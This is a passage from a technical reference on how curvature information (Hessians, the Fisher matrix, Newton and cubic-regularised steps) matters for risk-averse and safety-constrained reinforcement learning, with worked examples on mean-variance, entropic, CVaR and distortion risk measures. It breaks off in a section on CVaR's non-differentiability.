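# Curvature Information in Risk-Averse and Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning

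## Background: risk, safety constraints, gradients and curvature

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. The standard version maximises only the average total reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning also takes into account how bad the bad runs are, and safety-constrained reinforcement learning keeps a separate running cost below a limit. Most methods for either problem make many small changes to the agent's parameters, each in the direction that raises the objective fastest. How large a change can be before it does harm depends on the objective's curvature, which is how quickly its slope changes. Researchers disagree about whether a training method needs to measure that curvature.

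### Decision processes and policy gradients

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent acts through a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, a probability distribution over actions for each state. The policy's parameters $\theta$ are $d$ adjustable numbers, typically the weights of a neural network.

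An episode is one run from start to finish, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory $\tau$. The return of the episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $R(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. The return is a random variable because the policy draws its actions at random and the environment may respond at random. Standard reinforcement learning maximises only the mean of the return distribution, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$.

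To climb $J$ one needs its gradient, the vector of its $d$ first derivatives. This looks hopeless at first, because $J$ depends on transition probabilities that the agent does not know. The likelihood-ratio method gets round the problem, and Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, give the derivation in a few lines. Write $P(\tau;\theta)$ for the probability of a trajectory and use the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$:

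$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla P(\tau;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P(\tau;\theta)\big].$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy terms and transition terms, so its logarithm is a sum. The transition terms do not contain $\theta$ and vanish on differentiation, which leaves

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

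To estimate the gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$, the agent can run its policy several times, weight the log-probability gradients of each episode by that episode's return, and average the results. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, so in practice the agent subtracts a baseline (an estimate of the expected return) from each return to reduce the noise. The update is then $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\widehat{\nabla} J(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) point out in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* that practitioners typically pick the step size by hand and keep it fixed throughout training.

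### Scoring a distribution of returns

A risk measure is a rule that turns the whole distribution of returns into one number. Four of them matter here.

The simplest risk-averse objective is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \operatorname{Var}[R]$, where $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the aversion. This objective penalizes outcomes above the mean as much as outcomes equally far below it.

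The entropic risk measure is $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]$. When $\beta > 0$, the exponential gives more weight to low returns, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the measure approaches the mean, as Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) show in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*. The measure is closely related to mean-variance, since Vijayan and Prashanth (2022) expand it in *A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures* as $\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[R]$ plus terms of order $\beta^2$.

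Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes,

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u\,du,$$

where $q_u$ is the return that a fraction $u$ of episodes fall at or below. Setting $\alpha = 1$ recovers the mean, a limiting case noted in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025). Conventions differ here in an annoying way. When the random quantity is a cost, the bad tail is the upper one, and some authors, among them Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, index CVaR by the probability outside the tail, so that their 0.9 is the 0.1 of this definition.

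Distortion riskmetrics (DRMs) are a whole family. Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2025), in *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, define them through a distortion function $h$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with $h(0) = 0$, and the cumulative distribution $F$ of the return:

$$\rho_h(R) = \int_{-\infty}^0 \big[h(1-F(x)) - h(1)\big]dx + \int_0^\infty h(1-F(x))\,dx.$$

For a sample of $m$ episodes sorted from worst to best, this becomes a weighted sum in which the $i$-th worst return gets the weight $h\big(1-\tfrac{i-1}{m}\big) - h\big(1-\tfrac{i}{m}\big)$. If $h(t) = t$, every episode has weight $1/m$ and the result is the sample mean. If $h$ is convex (getting steeper to the right), the worst episodes get the largest weights. CVaR is the special case in which $h$ is flat up to $1-\alpha$ and then rises in a straight line to 1. *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion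 riskmetrics* (2023) associates risk aversion with a *concave* $h$, which is correct for losses, but for returns risk aversion corresponds to a convex $h$.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Policy A returns 12 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1. Policy B returns 15 or 3 with equal probability. The mean return is 10 for A and 9 for B, and both policies have a variance of 36.

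| Score | Policy A | Policy B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 9 | A |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 6.4 | 5.4 | A |
| Entropic, β = 0.05 | 8.8 | 8.1 | A |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 7.1 | 7.3 | B |
| CVaR, worst half | 8 | 3 | A |
| CVaR, worst tenth | −8 | 3 | B |
| DRM, h(t) = t² | 8.2 | 6.0 | A |
| DRM, h(t) = t⁶ | 2.6 | 3.2 | B |

Mean-variance puts A ahead by one point for every $\lambda$ because the two variances are equal, so its ranking does not reflect A's occasional disaster. The entropic measure's ranking changes somewhere between $\beta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, because the exponential responds to the skew of A's distribution as well as its spread. "Risk-averse" therefore does not identify a particular policy until both the measure and its parameter are fixed.

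### A limit on cost is something else

Safety-constrained learning usually keeps the objective and adds a constraint. In a constrained MDP, each step produces a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the problem is to maximise expected return subject to $J_C(\pi) \le b$, where $J_C$ is the expected cumulative cost and $b$ the limit. The standard method is to maximise the Lagrangian $J(\pi) - \nu\,(J_C(\pi) - b)$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. For a fixed multiplier $\nu$, this is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \nu c$. The algorithm raises $\nu$ while the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

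That scheme depends only on average costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averages 100. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode would produce the same adjustment to the multiplier. *SteinGate* (2026) is motivated by the same worry that many safe runs can mask rare catastrophes.

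Tetteh and Fleming tested nine combinations of five standard constrained algorithms and three simulated navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. But eight of the nine combinations also exceeded the limit on mean cost, so they mostly show constrained training failing to meet its own constraint. Only CPO on the easiest task kept the mean within the limit, at 19, while the tail exceeded it, at 139. It earned a return of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25. Each combination had only one to four training runs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the tails are so far over the limit that noise is an unlikely explanation.

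One can also combine the two ideas by making the risk measure itself the constraint, for example by maximising expected return while keeping the CVaR of cost under a limit. Prashanth and Fu survey this formulation and also report that finding the globally best mean-variance policy is NP-hard, even when the transition probabilities are known. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist. The alternative is local search from the current $\theta$, which depends on the shape of the objective nearby.

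### Steep directions, flat directions and saddles

The Hessian $H$ is the $d$-by-$d$ matrix of second derivatives of the objective. Together with the gradient $g$, it gives a quadratic approximation of the objective after a step $s$: $J(\theta + s) \approx J(\theta) + g^\top s + \tfrac12 s^\top H s$. Multiplying an eigenvector of $H$ by $H$ only stretches or flips it. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue, which equals the curvature in that direction. A negative eigenvalue means that the objective bends downward in that direction, as it does at a peak.

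The function $f(x,y) = -\tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2)$ is a long narrow ridge with its peak at the origin. Its gradient is $(-100x, -y)$, and its Hessian has eigenvalues −100 and −1. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - 100\eta$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$. With $\eta = 0.03$, the factor for $x$ is −2, so $x$ changes sign and doubles in size at every step, and the search diverges. With $\eta = 0.01$, $x$ reaches 0 in one step, but $y$ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Even the best fixed step size for both directions together, $\eta = 2/101$, needs 231 steps to shrink both coordinates that much.

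The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100, is the condition number $\kappa$. With the best fixed step size, each update multiplies the distance to the peak by $1 - \frac{2}{1+\kappa}$, a formula derived in *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021). When $\kappa$ is large, each update therefore makes very little progress. The upper limit on the step size is 2 divided by the largest curvature. Above this limit, updates on a quadratic diverge from almost every starting point, according to *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026). In the example, the exceptions are the points where $x = 0$.

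That ceiling also matters outside toy problems. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that the quadratic approximation partly predicts how real training behaves. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) explains why gradient descent on neural networks drives the largest eigenvalue up to the threshold $2/\eta$. Litman's result assumes full-batch gradients, which are computed on all the data. It may not carry over unchanged to policy gradients, which are estimated from a handful of sampled episodes.

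The Newton step, $s = -H^{-1}g$, uses the Hessian to rescale each direction separately and jumps to the stationary point of the quadratic model. In the example, it divides the steep component of the gradient by 100 and the flat one by 1, and reaches the peak in one step from any starting point.

The Newton step can also lead to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and the surface bends down in some directions and up in others. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this for minimisation with $5x^2 - y^2$. Flipping the sign for maximisation gives $-5x^2 + y^2$, whose Hessian has eigenvalues −10 and 2 at the origin. Gradient ascent leaves the saddle along $y$, but slowly, because the slope in that direction is proportional to $y$. Starting from $y = 0.001$ with $\eta = 0.1$,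 it needs 38 steps to reach $y = 1$. The Newton step from any point $(x,y)$ is $(-x,-y)$, which lands exactly on the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues fix this by dividing by the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Pachal and colleagues instead use cubic regularisation, which subtracts a penalty on the cube of the step length from the quadratic model.

Convergence theorems therefore distinguish between first-order and second-order stationary points. At a first-order stationary point, the gradient is nearly zero, which is true of both peaks and saddles. A second-order stationary point also has no direction of significant upward curvature. It is less clear how often this difference matters for policies. Dauphin and colleagues draw on theory for random functions of many variables, in which saddles outnumber local minima by a ratio that grows exponentially with the number of variables. They found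 a matching pattern in small image-classification networks but did not test policies.

The Hessian is also large. For a policy with a million parameters, it has $10^{12}$ entries, which the agent would have to estimate from noisy episodes.

### The Fisher matrix measures a different curvature

There is a second matrix in common use, and it is easy to confuse with the Hessian. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the log-probability gradients,

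$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)^\top\big],$$

taken over the states the policy visits and the actions it chooses there. It measures how fast behaviour changes as the parameters change. The usual yardstick for a change in behaviour is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the old and the new policy give to the old policy's actions; it is zero when the two policies are identical. For a small step $s$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12 s^\top F s$. In other words $F$ is a Hessian, but the Hessian of the KL divergence at the current parameters, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) states it.

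Suppose a robot draws its steering angle from a normal distribution and an update shifts the mean by one degree. If the standard deviation is ten degrees, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.005 and the robot drives much as before. If the standard deviation is one degree, the divergence is 0.5, a hundred times as large. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) uses this contrast to explain the natural gradient, $F^{-1}\nabla J$, which takes smaller steps where the policy is more sensitive to changes in its parameters.

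The formula for $F$ contains no reward, so doubling every reward or reversing its sign leaves $F$ unchanged. The Hessian of $J$ doubles in the first case and changes sign in the second, which turns peaks into valleys. $F$ also never has a negative eigenvalue, so it cannot be used to distinguish a saddle from a peak. Kakade (2001) acknowledges these limitations in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, which brought the method into reinforcement learning. The Hessian of the average reward has three terms, all involving the long-run values of actions. $F$ captures nothing of two of them and omits the weighting by value from the third.

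Part of the confusion comes from supervised learning, where a model fits known answers. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains that, in this setting, $F$ and the Hessian can be averages of the same second derivatives. $F$ averages them over the model's own predictions and the Hessian over the data, so the two agree when the model matches the data. A reward-maximising agent has no such data to match. Kakade defends $F$ on practical grounds, because far from a maximum the Hessian generally has eigenvalues of both signs and may be of little use.

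### Three views of what training needs

All the updates above have the form $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,M\,\nabla J(\theta)$ and differ only in the matrix $M$. *Convergence Analysis of the Approximate Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) lists gradient ascent, where $M$ is the identity, and natural gradient ascent, where $M = F^{-1}$. *An Approximate Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) also includes Newton's method, where $M = -H^{-1}$. For a risk-averse learner, the risk measure replaces $J$.

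Pachal and colleagues argue for using the Hessian of the objective itself. Only that matrix includes the risk measure's effect on the objective's curvature. They use it to prove convergence to second-order stationary points, but this approach requires estimating second derivatives from samples.

Methods that follow Kakade use the geometry of the policy, which the Fisher information matrix $F$ describes. Estimating $F$ takes little extra computation because the policy gradient already requires the same log-probability derivatives. Trust-region algorithms build on $F$ by limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. However, $F$ at a given $\theta$ is the same whether the goal is to improve the mean return or the return in the worst tenth of episodes.

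Vijayan and Prashanth use only gradients and form no matrices. Their method perturbs the parameters in random directions, compares the resulting risk scores, and updates the parameters to increase the score. They prove that it reaches a stationary point for mean-variance and for smooth distortion risk measures, but this guarantee is first-order, so the point could be a saddle.

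## What risk aversion does to the shape of the objective

Risk aversion changes the objective's second derivatives in two opposite ways. It bends the objective upward where a parameter moves probability from one outcome to another, creating stationary points that are not maxima. Where a parameter changes the outcomes themselves, risk aversion bends the objective downward, sometimes so sharply that no step size chosen in advance works. Both effects are reasons to measure curvature, but the Hessian helps much more with the second.

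### Mixing outcomes bends the objective upward

Suppose an agent tosses a weighted coin before each episode, follows policy 1 with probability $p$, and follows policy 2 otherwise. If the policies have mean returns $m_1$ and $m_2$ and variances $V_1$ and $V_2$, the agent's mean return is $pm_1 + (1-p)m_2$, a straight line in $p$. Its variance is

$$pV_1 + (1-p)V_2 + p(1-p)(m_1-m_2)^2.$$

The last term is the risk that the coin toss adds. A mean-variance objective subtracts this term, so its graph lies below the straight line between its endpoints. The objective is therefore convex in the return distribution, whereas expected return is linear in it.

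The entropic measure is convex too, because $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]$ is linear in $p$ and $-\frac1\beta\log$ is a convex function. For CVaR, the argument uses a standard formula:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_t\Big\{t - \tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-R)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(x)_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the maximizing $t$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return. For each fixed $t$, the expression in braces is linear in $p$, and the maximum of linear functions is convex.

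A convex function on an interval has its maximum at an endpoint, and any interior point where its slope is zero is a minimum. A learner that maximises such a function can therefore encounter stationary points that are the worst available policies.

The word "convex" causes some confusion here because finance also uses it for the benefit of diversification. If two independent bets each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, putting half the stake on each gives a variance of 1/8, while tossing a coin to choose one gives 1/4, the same as either bet alone. In *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, Acciaio and Svindland (2013) draw this distinction, noting that averaging random variables reduces risk but averaging distributions adds a risk factor. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) describes averaging distributions as a compound lottery,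 whose prizes are other lotteries. A policy that chooses its actions at random is a compound lottery.

### A two-action example

Let one action always pay 1 and the other always pay 0, and let $p$ be the probability of the first. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 3$ the objective is

$$\rho(p) = p - 3p(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p.$$

The first action is better because it yields more reward and carries no risk, so $\rho(1) = 1$ is higher than $\rho(0) = 0$. But the slope is $6p - 2$, which is negative for $p$ below 1/3, so the objective falls from 0 to its minimum of −1/3 at $p = 1/3$.

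A learner that starts at $p = 0.2$ has a slope of −0.8 and a curvature of 6. The three kinds of update behave as follows:

- Gradient ascent lowers $p$ until the agent always takes the worse action.
- The Newton step is $0.8/6 \approx 0.133$. It lands on $p = 1/3$, the worst policy of all, and stays there.
- A cubic-regularised step maximises $-0.8s + 3s^2 - \frac{M}{6}|s|^3$. For any step length $|s|$, this model scores a move to the left $1.6|s|$ higher than a move to the right. With $M = 100$ the best step is −0.2, which goes straight to the worse action.

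A positive second derivative at $p = 1/3$ proves that the point is not a maximum. A method that uses the second derivative will leave the point, whereas exact gradient ascent would stay there. However, the second derivative at one point does not show which end of the interval is higher, so second-order methods can rule out false stationary points without finding the global optimum.

The trap grows with risk aversion. For general $\lambda$, the minimum lies at $p = (\lambda-1)/(2\lambda)$, so there is no trap when $\lambda \le 1$. The trap covers the lower third of starting points at $\lambda = 3$ and approaches the lower half as $\lambda$ increases.

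Real policies rarely use $p$ itself as a parameter. A typical choice is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ can take any value. This rescales the axis but leaves the minimum at $p = 1/3$, so gradient ascent from 0.2 still moves $p$ the wrong way, toward 0. Newton's method first overshoots the minimum to about 0.57, where gradient ascent would increase $p$, but its next steps bring it back to 1/3.

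### From two actions to many parameters

With many parameters, the same upward bend appears as one extra term in the Hessian. Let $c$ be a constant equal to the current mean return. Differentiating the mean-variance objective twice gives

$$\nabla^2\big(J - \lambda\operatorname{Var}[R]\big) = \nabla^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda(R-c)^2\big] + 2\lambda\,\nabla J\,\nabla J^\top.$$

The first term is the Hessian of an ordinary expected value, with a penalised return in place of $R$, and it can have either sign. The second term is never negative, and it adds upward curvature in proportion to $\lambda$ along the direction in which the mean return changes fastest.

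Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, derive a counterpart of this term that holds for steps of any size. They penalise the variance of single-step rewards rather than that of the return. Their exact formula for the difference in objective between two policies contains $\lambda$ times the squared change in mean reward, so a policy gets a bonus for changing its mean reward in either direction. They drop the bonus, which leaves a valid lower bound on the improvement because a square cannot be negative.

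None of this makes the objective convex in $\theta$ as a whole. In a long episode, the probability of a trajectory is a product of many action probabilities, and the first term of the Hessian can outweigh the second. This raises the question of whether false stationary points persist outside one-step examples.

Earlier work had shown that expected return is "gradient dominated" when the policy can set each action probability directly, which means that every stationary point is a global optimum. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* that this property generally fails under risk aversion. Their objective applies a risk measure at every time step instead of once to the whole return. Their bound on the shortfall at a stationary point contains a residual that vanishes for expected return and scales as $1/\alpha$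 for CVaR. They also construct a problem in which the bound holds with equality, so no proof could remove the residual in general.

They illustrate the failure with a choice between two arms. Arm 1 costs 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while arm 2 always costs 0.5. Let $\theta$ be the probability of choosing arm 1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every outcome in the worst tenth costs 1 when $0.8\theta$ exceeds 0.1, so the objective equals 1 for every $\theta$ above 0.125. Seven eighths of all starting points lie on this plateau. The gradient and second derivative are both exactly zero there, so a Hessian gives the learner no more guidance than a gradient does.

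Their experiments on a 4-by-12 grid may show a related effect. Each move carries a penalty of 1, falling off a cliff carries a penalty of 100, and the shortest route runs along the edge. When the environment has no randomness, the shortest route is optimal at every risk level, yet the learner with $\alpha = 0.25$ settled on a longer one. A plausible reason is that a policy that still explores at random near the cliff risks falling, so gradient steps lead away from the edge before the policy becomes deterministic.

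In *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) apply CVaR once to the whole discounted cost. They regard the objective as highly non-convex, so they too prove convergence only to stationary points.

### Changing the outcomes bends it downward

Now suppose that the return is differentiable along each sample path. A simulator draws random noise $\xi$ from a distribution that does not depend on the policy, and the return is a smooth function $R(\theta,\xi)$. For example, $\xi$ could be the random price movement of an asset, and $\theta$ could set how much of it the agent holds.

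The gradient of the entropic measure follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla\Big(-\tfrac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]\Big) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\,\nabla R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]} = \mathbb{E}_q[\nabla R].$$

The subscript $q$ stands for the tilted distribution, which multiplies the probability of each path by the weight $w = e^{-\beta R}/\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]$. To differentiate again, note that both $\nabla R$ and the weight depend on $\theta$, and that the weight's own gradient is $-\beta w\,(\nabla R - \mathbb{E}_q[\nabla R])$. The product rule then gives

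$$\text{Hessian} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\nabla^2 R\big] - \beta\,\operatorname{Cov}_q(\nabla R).$$

The first term averages the curvature of the return, with extra weight on bad paths. The second subtracts $\beta$ times the covariance matrix of the path gradients. This term is large in directions where the effect of changing the parameters varies from one bad path to another.

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) proves this formula for losses averaged over a data set. The covariance term there has a plus sign because the learner minimises. The paper also shows that, for strongly convex losses, the ratio of the largest curvature to the tilt strength $t$, which plays the role of $\beta$, approaches a positive, finite limit as $t$ grows. When $t$ is large, the largest curvature therefore rises roughly in proportion to risk aversion, and the largest stable step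 size falls in inverse proportion.

The long narrow ridge from the background section can arise in just this way. Let $R = \xi x - \frac12(x^2+y^2)$, where $\xi$ is a standard normal variable. The mean return is $-\frac12(x^2+y^2)$, a round hill that gradient ascent with step size 1 climbs in a single step. The entropic objective is

$$-\tfrac12\big[(1+\beta)x^2 + y^2\big],$$

since $x$ controls exposure to the noise and $y$ does not. At $\beta = 99$ this is the earlier ridge with condition number 100, on which gradient ascent needed hundreds of steps and Newton's method one. This is the clearest case in favour of the Hessian, because risk aversion has stretched the problem in one direction and the Hessian records which one.

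The objective bends downward here and upward in the two-action example because the parameter plays a different role in each. In the two-action example, it set the probabilities of two fixed outcomes. Here it scales an exposure, as when an investor chooses how to split a stake. Some policies can be described either way. If a policy draws its steering angle from a normal distribution, $\theta$ can be treated as shifting the probabilities of angles or as shifting the angle produced by a given draw of noise. The two descriptions divide the Hessian into different terms, but the total is the same when both are valid.

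### How much steeper the bounds become

A smoothness constant $L$ is an upper bound on the size of the curvature at every $\theta$, and standard proofs for gradient methods use step sizes of about $1/L$. Vijayan and Prashanth derive such constants for policies without assuming that the return is differentiable along sample paths. For the mean-variance objective they obtain

$$L = M_rM_e\big(M_h + M_eM_d^2\big) + \lambda M_r^2M_e\big(3M_h + 5M_eM_d^2\big).$$

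$M_r$ bounds the absolute return, $M_e$ bounds the episode length, and $M_d$ and $M_h$ bound the gradient and Hessian of an action's log-probability. The second part grows linearly with $\lambda$ and contains the square of $M_r$.

For episodes of at most 100 steps, with returns between −10 and 10 and $M_d = M_h = 1$, the risk-neutral part is 101,000. A modest $\lambda$ of 0.1 adds 503,000, which shrinks the guaranteed-safe step size by a factor of about six. For long episodes, the factor is close to $1 + 5\lambda M_r$.

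Distortion riskmetrics behave similarly. Their constant is

$$L = 2M_rM_e\big(M_hM_{h'} + M_eM_d^2(M_{h'} + M_{h''})\big),$$

where $M_{h'}$ and $M_{h''}$ bound the first and second derivatives of the distortion function $h$. (The subscript in $M_h$ is unrelated to the distortion function, unfortunately.) For $h(t) = t^6$, the more risk-averse of the two distortions in the background table, the derivative bounds are 6 and 30. With the same episode figures, $L$ comes out about 36 times as large as it does for the plain mean.

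These are worst-case bounds, and a real policy may never come near them. They show that a step size that is provably safe for the mean may not be safe for a risk-averse objective, but not that training will fail.

### When rare catastrophes dominate

For extreme risks the failure is more than a possibility in a bound. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, published in August 2026, study the minimisation of

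$$F(x) = f(x) + \gamma\,p(x),$$

where $f$ is an average loss, $p$ measures an extreme risk such as the probability of a catastrophe, and $\gamma$ is a weight. The trade-off is meaningful only if the two parts have similar size at the optimum, so $\gamma$ must be roughly $1/p$ there. A one-in-a-million catastrophe calls for a weight of about a million. Their results concern stochastic optimisation in general, not reinforcement learning specifically, and their theorems assume that $F$ is convex in the decision variables. The two-action example shows that risk-averse policy objectives can easily violate the spirit of that assumption, since there the learner has to maximise a convex function.

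The paper's opening example estimates an extreme quantile of a standard normal variable $Z$ by minimising $x + \frac{1}{1-q}\mathbb{E}[(Z-x)_+]$ over $x$. The minimiser is the $q$-quantile, and the minimum is the CVaR of the upper tail. The second derivative is $\varphi(x)/(1-q)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For $q = 1 - 10^{-5}$, this is about 40,000 at $x = 0$ and about 4.5 at the quantile, near $x = 4.3$.

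Lam and Meesena ran stochastic gradient descent, which estimates gradients from random samples, for 2,000 steps from $x = 0$. With a step size of $10^{-5}$, the search moved forward very slowly. With $10^{-4}$, it jumped past the quantile to about 5.4 and then returned very slowly, because the slope beyond the quantile is never more than 1 and moving a distance of 1 at that step size takes at least 10,000 steps. Larger step sizes sent the search outside the plotted range. Runs that started above the quantile all converged with a well-chosen step size, but those that started below it failed at every step size unless they were already very close.

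The curvature of a catastrophe's probability $p$ rises with the probability itself. If $p = e^{\psi}$ for some smooth function $\psi$, then $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\psi$ and $\nabla^2p = p\,(\nabla\psi\nabla\psi^\top + \nabla^2\psi)$. Where a catastrophe is a thousand times as likely, the risk term is roughly a thousand times as steep and as curved, so a step size small enough for the dangerous region is far too small everywhere else.

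Their Theorem 2 turns this into an impossibility result for a family of problems in which the risk at the optimum shrinks like $e^{-\Lambda}$ as the rarity level $\Lambda$ rises. From an unsafe start, any nonincreasing step-size schedule fixed in advance needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in $\Lambda$. This happens even with exact gradients, so the slowdown comes from the shape of the objective, not from sampling noise.

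Each problem in the family minimises $u^2 + v + e^{\Lambda-u-v}$ over non-negative $u$ and $v$, starting from $(\Lambda/4, 0)$. The proof considers two cases. If the first step size is at least $e^{-\Lambda/2}$, the very large initial gradient moves $v$ exponentially far past its target, and each later step brings it back by at most one step size. If the first step size is smaller, $v$ may behave well, but $u$ must shrink from $\Lambda/4$ and loses only a tiny fraction of its value per step.

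At $\Lambda = 20$ the start is $(5, 0)$ and the optimum is $(0.5, 19.5)$. The Newton figures below, and the gradient-descent counts beside them, are this reference's own calculation and not results from the paper. Write $E = e^{20-u-v}$ for the risk term. The Hessian is then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}2+E & E\\ E & E\end{pmatrix},$$

and the Newton step changes $u$ by $\tfrac12 - u$ and $v$ by $u + \tfrac12 - \tfrac1E$.

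| Start | Risk term | Largest curvature | Newton's method | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), unsafe | 3.3 million | 6.5 million | about 18 steps to the optimum | about 124,000 steps to get within a factor of two of the minimum value |
| (0.5, 29.5), safe | 0.00005 | 2 | first step moves $v$ by about −22,000 | about 35 steps to the optimum |

From the unsafe start, the first Newton step puts $u$ exactly on its optimal value of 0.5. Each step also raises $u + v$ by almost 1 until the sum nears 20, and the last few steps converge very fast. Gradient descent does far worse even with the best fixed step size, which is about $10^{-5}$. Its first step moves it to roughly $(38, 33)$, and it needs all its remaining steps to come back.

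Starting from the safe point reverses the ranking. The risk term there is so small that the objective is almost a straight line in $v$, with slope 1 and curvature 0.00005. The Newton step, which is the slope divided by the curvature, is about 22,000 units long, although the quadratic model is reliable only over a distance of about 1. Restricting $v$ to non-negative values stops the step at $(0.5, 0)$, where the risk term is 294 million. Newton's method would take about 23 steps to climb back from there. This detour matters little in a simulation, but an agent that acts in the world while it learns would move from one of the safest policies to one of the most dangerous in a single update.

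Newton's method without modification therefore fails where a cautious learner would start. Newton-type methods need some limit on step length, and one purpose of cubic regularisation is to provide it.

Lam and Meesena propose two measures, neither of which uses second derivatives. The first is to start at a point whose extreme risk is already no greater than at the optimum (the "safe start" of the title). The second is variance reduction, which makes estimates of rare events less noisy. The usual technique is importance sampling, which simulates the rare event more often than it would naturally occur and reweights the results. Without it, estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million runs. By Theorem 1, the two measures together keep the number of samples needed below exponential growth. By Theorem 3, a safe start alone can still fail when the gradient estimates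 are too noisy.

In a portfolio problem with ten assets and a CVaR level of one in 100,000, combining a safe start with variance reduction found a near-optimal allocation in all 100 runs at a step size of 0.1 and in 98 of 100 at a step size of 1. The combination failed in every run at the four other step sizes. Runs that lacked either the safe start or the variance reduction failed at every step size. So a safe start widens the choice of step sizes, but the step size still needs tuning.

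Their last experiment complicates the argument for curvature. They trained a small neural network to classify telescope images, aiming for more than 80% accuracy while keeping at least 99% of correct answers unchanged under random noise. The safe start was an already trained network with one number changed so that it predicted nearly the same class for every image, which made it inaccurate but very stable. Plain stochastic gradient descent met both targets from the safe start at two step sizes, but never from the unsafe start. Adam, a first-order optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, met them from the unsafe start at two of its step sizes and from the safe start at three.

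Theorem 2 does not cover Adam, because Adam adjusts its step sizes using the observed gradients. The theorem is strong evidence against fixing step sizes in advance, but much weaker evidence that a learner needs a Hessian.

For a reinforcement learner, a safe start would presumably be a cautious policy that already avoids the catastrophe, and variance reduction would require a simulator that can produce failures on demand. It is not known whether the guarantees hold for non-convex policy objectives.

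### CVaR has a kink where its curvature should be

The argument so far assumes that the Hessian exists and that a learner can estimate it. CVaR, probably the most popular tail measure in this literature, is a problem for both assumptions. In its formula above, the function $(t-R)_+$ has slope 1 in $t$ when the return is below $t$ and slope 0 when it is above. Its second derivative is zero on both sides and does not exist at the kink, where the return equals $t$.

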